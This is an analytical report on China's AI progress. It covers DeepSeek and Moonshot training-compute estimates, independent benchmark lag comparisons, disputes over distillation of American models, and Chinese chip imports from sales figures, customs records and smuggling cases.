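When DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed investors in January 2025, the figure most people quoted was $5.576 million, the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on. That figure is based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, including 119,000 hours for training on longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

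DeepSeek's published training cost is roughly what a customer would have paid to rent the chips for the final run. DeepSeek stated next to the figure that it excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the hardware. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $61 million at an illustrative $30,000 each. Post-training used the outputs of a model from the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU hours reported for post-training presumably do not include training that model.

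Many writers nevertheless compared the figure with much broader ones. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares V3's $5–6 million with about $100 million for GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's chip-hours, so nobody outside the company can calculate both figures on the same basis.

Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, made a closer comparison in a January 2025 essay. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 cost roughly what one would expect from the usual fall in costs. He is not a neutral source either, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and his essay argued for export controls. But his claim fits the arithmetic better than a twentyfold breakthrough does.

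The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated at about the same time that DeepSeek had spent around $1.6 billion on servers. This is compatible with the $5.6 million figure, which it is often cited to refute, because a company can own a large fleet of chips and use a small part of it for two months. The lower figure is a plausible cost for one training run, but it is useless as an estimate of the cost of building a company that can do one. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were.

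### The reports of 2026

The same rule works for newer models if the developer publishes both inputs. The table uses figures from *Kimi K2* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and the abstract of Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K3* (2026). The GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 figures come from launch announcements by Zhipu AI and Alibaba.

| Model | Released | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Estimated pretraining operations |
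|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 | 28.5 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3.5 (largest open model) | February 2026 | 17 | Not given at launch | 1.0 × 10^23 per trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
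| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 | Not given at launch | 6.3 × 10^23 per trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 | 45 | 4.3 × 10^24 |

The compute estimates depend heavily on the missing token counts. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as K2, it would have needed about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, the same as V4-Pro. If it was trained on 33 trillion tokens, as V4-Pro was, it would have needed 2.1 × 10^25. Alibaba said only that Qwen3.5's training data was significantly larger than Qwen3's, which it had reported as 36 trillion tokens. If the total token count also rose, Qwen3.5 took at least 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

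DeepSeek gives two counts of active parameters for V4.1-Flash, 8 billion for each token it reads in a prompt and 16 billion for each token it writes. The first count is lower because the second half of the network can skip most of the prompt. In training, however, the model has to predict every token, so an estimate of training compute should use 16 billion. Using 8 billion would halve the estimate. DeepSeek also says that V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter of V4-Pro's active parameters. That is true of the average of the two counts, 12 billion, but 16 billion is about a third.

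DeepSeek now publishes less about its hardware. The abstract of the V3 report gave the model's chip-hours, but the abstract, introduction and pretraining chapter of the V4 report contain no chip-hours, cluster size or cost. The V4 report describes tests of one piece of software on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, in which the software ran general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as the alternatives. Those tests cover running models, not training them, and the released version of the software is for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek gives detailed training settings for V4.1-Flash, including a batch size of 100.6 million tokens, but these don't help an outsider work out how many chips it used.

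If developers disclose the type and number of chips and the training time, outsiders can estimate a model's training compute without knowing the number of tokens. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean government-backed model whose developers planned pretraining around roughly 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 860,000 chip-hours. The B200's peak 16-bit speed is about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, so at 35% of peak the budget would be about 2.4 × 10^24 operations.

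For V4-Pro, an analyst has to estimate the chip hours by running the calculation in reverse. If DeepSeek's chips worked at the same rate as they did for V3, pretraining took about 7.9 million H800 hours, equivalent to 5,500 chips running for 60 days. The true figure could easily be half or twice that. 5,500 chips would be little more than 1% of the H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China had legally bought. A final pretraining run evidently uses a small share of national compute, and its size is weak evidence of how much compute a lab has for experiments or for serving its users.

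Counting one training run for every new model would also exaggerate the total. DeepSeek (2025) lists eight model releases from V3 to V3.2, and according to The Decoder, the models between V3 and V4 all kept V3's design. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2's base model on another 15 trillion tokens. This extra training was about as large as the original run, but an analyst who treated K2.5 as wholly new might count the original 15.5 trillion tokens twice.

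The rule behind these estimates doesn't count post-training, and this gap is growing. Post-training accounted for 0.2% of V3's chip-hours. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, and then trained a single model to imitate all of them. For V4.1-Flash, it increased the number of tasks and attempts further.

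### Chinese methods that others adopted

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, saves memory. While a language model generates text, it normally stores two long lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. DeepSeek's method stores one short list from which the model can reconstruct both. V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, instead of the 32,768 that the standard design would need. Moonshot used the method in *Kimi K2*, and the Korean developers used it in A.X K2.

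DeepSeek also found a better way to spread work among the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips holding the others sit idle. The usual remedy was to penalise imbalance during training, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a small bonus or handicap in the router's choice, and adjusts it after every training step according to how busy the expert was. Yandex, a Russian company, uses this method in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

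The Yandex model also uses Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's method for reducing computation on long texts. In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every token before it, so the millionth token requires a million comparisons in every layer. Kimi Delta Attention instead gives each layer a fixed-size table. When a token arrives, the layer weakens some of the table's contents, corrects what it had stored under a similar key, and adds the new information. It then reads its output from the table, so the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

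A table of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text, so Moonshot keeps full attention in some layers, 24 of the 93 in K3. The work that grows with the length of the text is therefore about a quarter of what it would be if every layer used full attention. Yandex used almost the same proportion, 12 of 48 layers, in a model it published less than four months after Moonshot's K3 report. *Complex KDA* (2026), published two months after that report, proposes an extension of the method.

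Chinese labs also adopt ideas from abroad. In 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan and several collaborators published the Muon optimiser, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Moonshot found that Muon clearly beat the standard procedure at equal compute, and used a modified version to train K2. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4. By September 2026 Zhipu AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek had all used a variant that treats each part of the attention mechanism separately. DeepSeek also credits OpenAI for a technique that stabilised V4's training.

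### Efficiency estimates from many models

A comparison of two models can mislead because one of them may be unusual. Researchers therefore collect many models with known sizes, data and scores, and estimate how much the passage of time helps after accounting for scale. Ho and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. Their approach amounts to fitting an equation of this form:

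loss = E + A ÷ (N × e^(gt))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(ht))^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is its number of parameters, D is its number of training tokens and t is the date in years. Ho and colleagues estimate the other terms from the data. The important ones are g and h, the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more useful. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

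Moonshot says that K3's design, training and data together made its scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. The models came out a year apart, so if the claim is right, Moonshot has roughly kept up with the long-run trend. The company did not explain in its announcement how it measured the gain.

DeepSeek's reports allow two rough estimates of efficiency gains within one company. DeepSeek considers V4.1-Flash's base model comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and the table implies that it took 2.2 times less compute, with less than five months between the releases. The second comparison suggests a much smaller gain. V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute than V3 alone and beat the later V3.2 base model on most of DeepSeek's internal tests, but scored lower on one coding test, with 56.8 against 63.9. The estimated gain depends heavily on which models and tests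 the analyst chooses.

Training compute also does not measure how efficiently a model runs, which is much of what DeepSeek has been trying to improve. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation as V3.2 for each new token and 10% as much memory to store the context. V4.1-Flash cuts the memory that must stay on the chip to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs. High-bandwidth memory is scarce in China, so these savings may matter more to a Chinese developer than a cheaper training run.

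Fitting separate rates of improvement for Chinese and American models would leave out the most important American ones, because their developers no longer publish parameter or token counts. The American data would come mostly from open models such as Llama. DeepSeek's V3 took 11 times less compute than Llama 3.1 405B and came out five months later, while the general trend would predict a factor of about 1.5 over that period. But Meta had chosen not to use a mixture of experts, a design Google researchers had developed years earlier, because it wanted stable training.

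Borrowing between countries makes a national rate still harder to measure. If Moonshot improves an American optimiser and an American lab adopts the improvement a month later, both countries' models get better and we cannot tell from the equation whose engineers were responsible. Any measured difference between the countries might come from cleaner data or distillation. Public reports can show that Chinese engineers contribute important methods, but not that Chinese efficiency as a whole improves at a particular rate.

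*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that some methods save a larger fraction of compute in larger training runs. It attributes most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to one such change, the switch to the transformer design used in today's language models. If this is also true of new methods, a country with fewer chips would benefit less from the same published idea.

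### Paper and citation counts

Some comparisons of countries' AI research count publications and citations. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* credited China with 23.2% of the world's AI publications in 2023 and 22.6% of citations, compared with 13.0% of citations for the United States. The United States led among the 100 most-cited papers of that year, with 50 to China's 34. It also produced 40 notable models in 2024, compared with China's 15, though deciding which models are notable takes some judgement.

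These measures differ because most AI papers have nothing to do with building a leading model. A count of papers gives one on recognising crop disease from images the same weight as DeepSeek's 300-author report on V4. Companies can also keep their most valuable methods secret, which lowers their count without making their models worse. Universities, by contrast, have an incentive to publish more, and many in China paid staff bonuses for journal articles until the government told them to stop in 2020.

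Citations filter out work that nobody uses, but researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2024) found in *Paper Tiger?* that this home bias was larger in China than in any other major country, across nearly all the scientific fields they studied. After they corrected for it, China ranked fourth in citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. They studied science in general, so the correction for AI alone could be larger or smaller.

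## Independent tests of Chinese models

Developers choose which results to publish in their technical reports, so analysts put more trust in tests that others have run. Testers often report how many months a model is behind the frontier, but that number depends on which test and score they choose.

### How to calculate a lag

The scores in this table are invented. All five models come out in the same year.

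| Release month | Country | Coding test | Maths test |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | United States | 60 | 45 |
| March | United States | 70 | 60 |
| May | United States | 80 | 80 |
| June | China | 62 | 30 |
| July | China | 75 | 45 |

An American model first scored at least 75 in coding in May, and a Chinese model did so in July, a lag of two months. The lag is five months at a coding score of 60, from January to June, and six months at a maths score of 45. The lag also depends on how an analyst treats the gaps between releases. No American model scored exactly 75 in coding, but a line drawn between the March and May scores reaches 75 in April, which makes the lag three months.

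### Estimates from 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines ten tests, many of them of office work and coding, into one index. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives its score as 55. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The gap had roughly quadrupled in six weeks, presumably because of newer American models, so figures from this index should be given with their dates.

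A score on the Artificial Analysis index also needs a version number. Kimi K3 scored 57 when it was tested in July, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* gives it 44 on a later version. Anyone who compared K3's original 57 with K3.1 Pro's 55 would wrongly conclude that Moonshot's models had got worse.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together, so the models don't all have to take the same tests. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

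*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it takes the best open model available and finds the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This is close to a comparison of China with the United States, because Chinese developers made the three leading open models in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

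The rule is generous to the open models, which count as level if they score higher in 5% of statistical resamples. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag grew to six months. They also found an average gap of 8 index points. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equal about seven months of progress.

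The choice of index matters even more. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) put Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index. scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Commentators also disagreed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, while Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the lag was six months, and at least four.

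The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, downloads Chinese models and tests them on servers it controls. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek's V4-Pro nine tests in five subjects and found it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI treats each model as an exam candidate:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

It reports capability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time on questions that V4-Pro had an even chance of answering correctly.

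CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts Zhipu AI's June model level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and level on cyber tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. A change of tests may account for much of China's apparent gain of two months since April. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4-Pro did badly, from its results table. On seven of the eight tests for which the July report gives both models' results, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro scored within about two points of each other. The exception was a cyber test on which CAISI had estimated V4-Pro's score from a sample.

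CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested only Kimi K3's cyber skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The two institutes did not say how many months K3 trailed the American models. The British institute did estimate a lag in months in a separate analysis of cyber skills, its first public one on the subject (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). According to NDTV, that analysis found that leading open models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

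METR, an American research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It pays skilled people to do the tasks, records how long they take, and then runs each model six times on every task. A model's "time horizon" is the human working time at which its predicted success rate is 50%. In 2025 METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were similar to frontier models from late 2024. The update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* runs to May 2026, but the last Chinese model added was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. METR also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its work is therefore of little help in estimating how far Chinese models lag behind the frontier in 2026.

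| Source | Models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.5 |
| scaling01, Epoch AI index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, cyber tasks | 4–7 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open against closed models, January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
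| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's published scores | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | About 2 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese against US models since 2023 | 7 on average |

### Why the estimates disagree

The two figures for V4-Pro differ by six months. DeepSeek picked the tests for its own report, while CAISI committed to a set of tests before seeing any results.

Contamination may explain part of the difference. Developers train models on web text that includes public test questions, often with their answers, so a model can recall an answer it could not have worked out. To guard against this, CAISI wrote PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. V4-Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, and 44% on PortBench. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% and 60%.

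OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini showed a similar drop, from 73% to 41% on PortBench. Either the American model is contaminated to the same degree, or PortBench is harder and better at separating strong models from middling ones. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, also came second on AA-Briefcase, a set of office tasks that Artificial Analysis keeps secret, with a rating of 1,543 to Claude Fable 5's 1,574. These results don't establish that Chinese training data contain more test questions than American training data do.

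How a model compares with others can depend more on what a test covers than on whether the test is kept secret. According to The Decoder, K3 came first in a human-preference ranking for front-end coding, but it solved only about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

Easier maths tests are no longer useful for comparing leading models. V4-Pro scored 96% or 97% on CAISI's three maths tests, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. One of those tests has only 30 questions, so each question is worth more than three percentage points. In CAISI's formula, the information a question provides about a model is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. That product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.04 when p is 96%, so it takes six or seven questions at 96% to provide as much information as one at 50%. Including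 these tests in a simple average makes all the models look closer in ability than they are.

Headline percentages can be even more misleading. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* cites a US lead of 2.7% from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The figure comes from Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. The ratings were 1,503 and 1,464, but the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the lead would fall to 1.6% and nothing else would change. Ignoring ties, a difference of 39 points means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, which is based on a different ranking, LiveBench. An analyst would need the history of American scores on LiveBench to convert that gap into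 months of lag.

Testers' settings also affect the results. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Zhipu AI recommends. CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for its capability tests, so it compared GLM-5.2 with versions that the public could not use.

CAISI also limits how many tokens a model may use on programming and cyber tasks. A limit in dollars would be more favourable to models that are cheap but use many tokens. V4-Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs. A forum user, louismegatron, argues that Chinese models could match American time horizons by attempting each task twice and still cost less. If a model had a 50% chance on every task, a second attempt would raise its success rate to 75%. But METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its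 time horizon and always failed on another third. A second attempt would raise such a model's success rate only from 50% to about 58%, and its user would still have to recognise which attempt had worked.

Published error margins don't cover any of these choices. CAISI gives V4-Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way. American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight months after GPT-5, so 28 points equals about two weeks of progress at that rate.

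### Models that outsiders cannot test

Testers compare release dates, but a developer may finish a model long before releasing it. The lag between finished models is:

lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched it for a limited project on 7 April, and on 9 June released Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates as about equally capable. The delay between staff access and the release of a comparable model was therefore about three and a half months, if the February version was as good as the one Anthropic later described, which scaling01 is not certain of. A similar adjustment in the forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* raises Kimi K2.6's lag from under two months to about six.

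Release delays are harder to establish for Chinese models. The same post includes a guess that Moonshot finished K2.6 at most a couple of weeks before release, but gives no evidence for it. Chinese developers also keep the parameters of some strong models private, as Willison notes Alibaba did with Qwen 3.7 Max in May. Comparisons of open with closed models leave out these models, which can make China look further behind than it is.

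### The distillation dispute

American developers say that Chinese firms have caught up partly by distilling American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the commentator She Zongming (2026) writes that the pressure grew in the autumn, when three US security agencies became involved, Anthropic made further accusations, and OpenAI published its first public report on countering distillation.

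Outsiders can't check figures that come from a company's own logs, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how many of them a developer used for training. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 160 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro. Distillation on this scale could not replace pretraining, but it could matter a great deal in post-training, where developers use far less text and choose it more carefully.

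Moonshot replied that K3's improvement came mainly from original work on the model's architecture and that it had not copied existing models. DeepSeek said in 2025 that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages in its training data may have included text generated by those models. Moonshot's reply and the American accusations could both be largely true, because a developer can train a new architecture on another model's answers. K3's released files can't show whether this happened, because they don't include the training data.

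Test results provide only indirect evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at cyber tasks. This is plausible because a model can't learn much from questions that its teacher refuses to answer, but Moonshot may also have put less effort into cyber skills. scaling01 looked for a date when large-scale distillation might have begun, and found that Chinese scores had risen faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. scaling01 doesn't consider this a good estimate, because labs that are behind may find progress easier even without distillation.

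Stronger defences against distillation should, in principle, help to test how much Chinese progress depends on it. She Zongming says that Chinese firms went quiet for two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences, which increased suspicion, and that K3.1 Pro then disproved the idea that Chinese progress depends entirely on distillation. Neither the pause nor the recovery is clear evidence. According to Willison, DeepSeek released a new version of V4-Pro on 12 August and Tencent released a model with 770 billion parameters on 29 August. Moonshot could also have trained K3.1 Pro on outputs it already had, if it had any. A longer lag would be no easier to interpret. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months, but cites export controls and immature chip technology as well as the crackdown on distillation.

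If distillation contributed much, Chinese models' scores rose more than Chinese methods improved, and efficiency estimates based on those scores are too favourable. The lag would also depend on continued access to American models. But distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a model that only copied another would seldom beat it, and K3 beat every American model in the front-end coding ranking.

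### From a lag to compute and forecasts

A short lag in model performance can coexist with a large gap in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Algorithmic progress lets followers use less compute. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer who trains a model seven months after a rival needs only about 55% as much for the same result. The lag also doesn't measure how many customers a country's chips can serve.

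Inferring capability from compute is just as unsafe as inferring compute from capability, because better methods or distillation could change the relationship between them. The blogger gleech assumes that relationship is fixed when arguing that Chinese developers are so short of compute that they can't have matched American models.

Forecasts depend heavily on the index. When scaling01 extended the trends from July 2026, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch AI's. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a 90% interval of about 9 to 14 months. That is around twice K3's lag on the same index, because the usual lag measures how long ago American models were at China's present level, and Chinese developers may need more time to make the same progress.

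A constant lag can also hide a growing difference in capability. Before reasoning models appeared in late 2024, the frontier on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year, so a five-month lag equalled 2.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag equals almost 6 points.

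## Chip imports: sales figures, customs records and smuggling cases

The firmest evidence of how many chips China has comes from the financial reports of the American companies that sold chips there legally, because listed companies must publish their revenue and can face penalties for misstating it. Customs records cover more of the trade but describe the goods vaguely. Analysts estimating smuggling start from indictments and journalists' investigations, then have to guess how much those missed.

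### Legal sales

Analysts estimate how many of each chip Nvidia sold in China from its revenue:

chips sold = revenue from the product ÷ average price

Neither input is usually available in full. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists its sources as earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' research and press coverage.

The H20 is the easiest case because Nvidia designed it for China and sometimes reported its sales separately, such as $4.6 billion for the quarter to 27 April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts total Chinese imports of the chip at almost $18 billion. At that total, ChinaTalk's count of 1,495,352 chips implies an average price of about $12,000. The count is less exact than it looks because it comes from dividing revenue by price. The same revenue would represent 1.8 million chips at an average of $10,000, or 1.3 million at $14,000.

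Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 side by side for about a year, so an analyst must also divide the revenue between them. An error in that split affects the estimated number of chips more than the estimated compute, because the faster chip cost more. If an A800 cost $12,000 and an H800 $30,000, a billion dollars would buy 83,000 A800s, equivalent to 26,000 H100s, or 33,000 H800s, equivalent to 33,000 H100s.

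A100 sales to China are the hardest to count, because Nvidia sold the same chip everywhere and analysts have to estimate China's share. Nvidia's regional revenue figures are only a rough guide, since for years the company assigned revenue by the customer's billing address. In the year to January 2025, Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue but less than 2% of its shipments.

ChinaTalk's estimates, which mostly use Epoch AI's data, are as follows.

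| Chip | Period of legal sale | Estimated number sold to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| AMD MI250X | To October 2022 | 3,000 | 582 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| AMD MI308X | 2024 to April 2025 | 32,500 | 21,523 |
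| Total | | 1,966,141 | 462,724 |

ChinaTalk rounds the total to 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000, and attributes most of the uncertainty to the A100. If only the A100 estimate were wrong, China would have had to buy 2.7 times as many A100s as ChinaTalk estimates for the total to reach 570,000.

One conversion in the table looks wrong. ChinaTalk describes AMD's MI308X as equivalent to the H20 but counts it as 0.66 H100e, while an H20 is 0.15. Using 0.15 for both would reduce the total by about 17,000 H100e, which is well within the interval.

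### H200 deliveries in 2026

ChinaTalk left out Nvidia's H200 because nobody had confirmed the orders. In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler of the US Commerce Department said deliveries had since begun but were very limited, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

The only hard figure is Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of the $107.6 billion it earned from data centres in that period. Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold. A source quoted by Reuters put the unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server at more than 6 million yuan in October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. That earlier price works out at about $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server. If Nvidia charged $20,000 to $40,000 per chip, it sold 60,000 to 120,000 H200s that quarter.

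Fewer chips seem to have reached the mainland. AsiaOne reported that "several" internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If "several" means three to six, the mainland has gained 30,000 to 60,000 H100e, and its legal imports now total about 500,000. Beijing may allow more, but the technology publication The Information reported in July that approvals for training models could total fewer than 200,000 chips.

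Adding the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would raise the total to about 1.1 million H100e. Nvidia's revenue already casts doubt on that stockpile, and so do reports about the company's H200 production. IFP, an American think tank, wrote that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it reportedly paused production to wait for Beijing. The other 350,000 would have to come from older stock or from production after the pause, which is possible because Nvidia said in mid-March that it was restarting.

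Three people told Reuters that small quantities of these chips had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes. Bringing an H200 into the mainland without Beijing's approval would break Chinese rules, but not necessarily American ones if the chip had left the United States with a licence.

*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia has now stopped these shipments and left them out of its forecast. But Nvidia's statement covered licensed "Hopper" products, the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20. It may not apply to the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful card that needs no such licence. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of these cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If each card had the H20's speed, the orders would come to 450,000 H100e, almost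 as much as everything in the table above. However, the orders don't show that any cards were delivered, and Beijing effectively blacklisted a similar Nvidia card in 2025.

### What customs records contain

Nearly every country classifies traded goods with the Harmonized System, a shared list of six-digit codes. Heading 8471 covers computers, and an AI server usually falls under one of its codes for processing units, as does an ordinary server that runs a company's email. When companies ship the processor boards separately, they often declare them under a code for computer parts that also covers many cheap components.

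Analysts can learn more by dividing a shipment's value by the number of machines in it. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that customs officers seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit in June 2026. (The headline is in Singapore dollars.) The servers were worth about US$180,000 each, far more than an ordinary server, but the shipper had declared them as "computer components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officers later intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million, which the shipper had declared as electric components. If these shipments had got through, analysts searching the trade statistics for servers would have looked under the wrong code.

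Records of chips traded on their own are also unreliable. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import around 15% of the world's chip production, but US customs recorded only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, when world chip exports were about $800 billion. Many of the missing chips presumably arrived inside phones, servers and other products. United Nations data also list Hong Kong and mainland China separately, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong can count as an export twice.

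Customs data are still useful because other evidence on China is so incomplete. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the figure for known Chinese systems as a minimum when they compared countries' AI computing capacity. They also compiled a monthly series of the world's AI-related imports.

### Servers from Malaysia

Analysts can compare the exporting and importing countries' records of the same trade, which they call mirror data. This can help detect smuggling because chips hidden from customs in one country may still be declared in the other. Malaysia introduced permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025, so smugglers have a reason to hide them from Malaysian officials. Selling the chips is not illegal in China, so buyers have less reason to hide them from Chinese officials.

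*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

Trade records also differ for legitimate reasons. An importing country usually includes freight and insurance in the value of goods, and an exporting country usually doesn't. Even if these added 10%, they would explain only $60 million of the gap. Goods still at sea at year-end also have little effect, because the comparison covers two full years.

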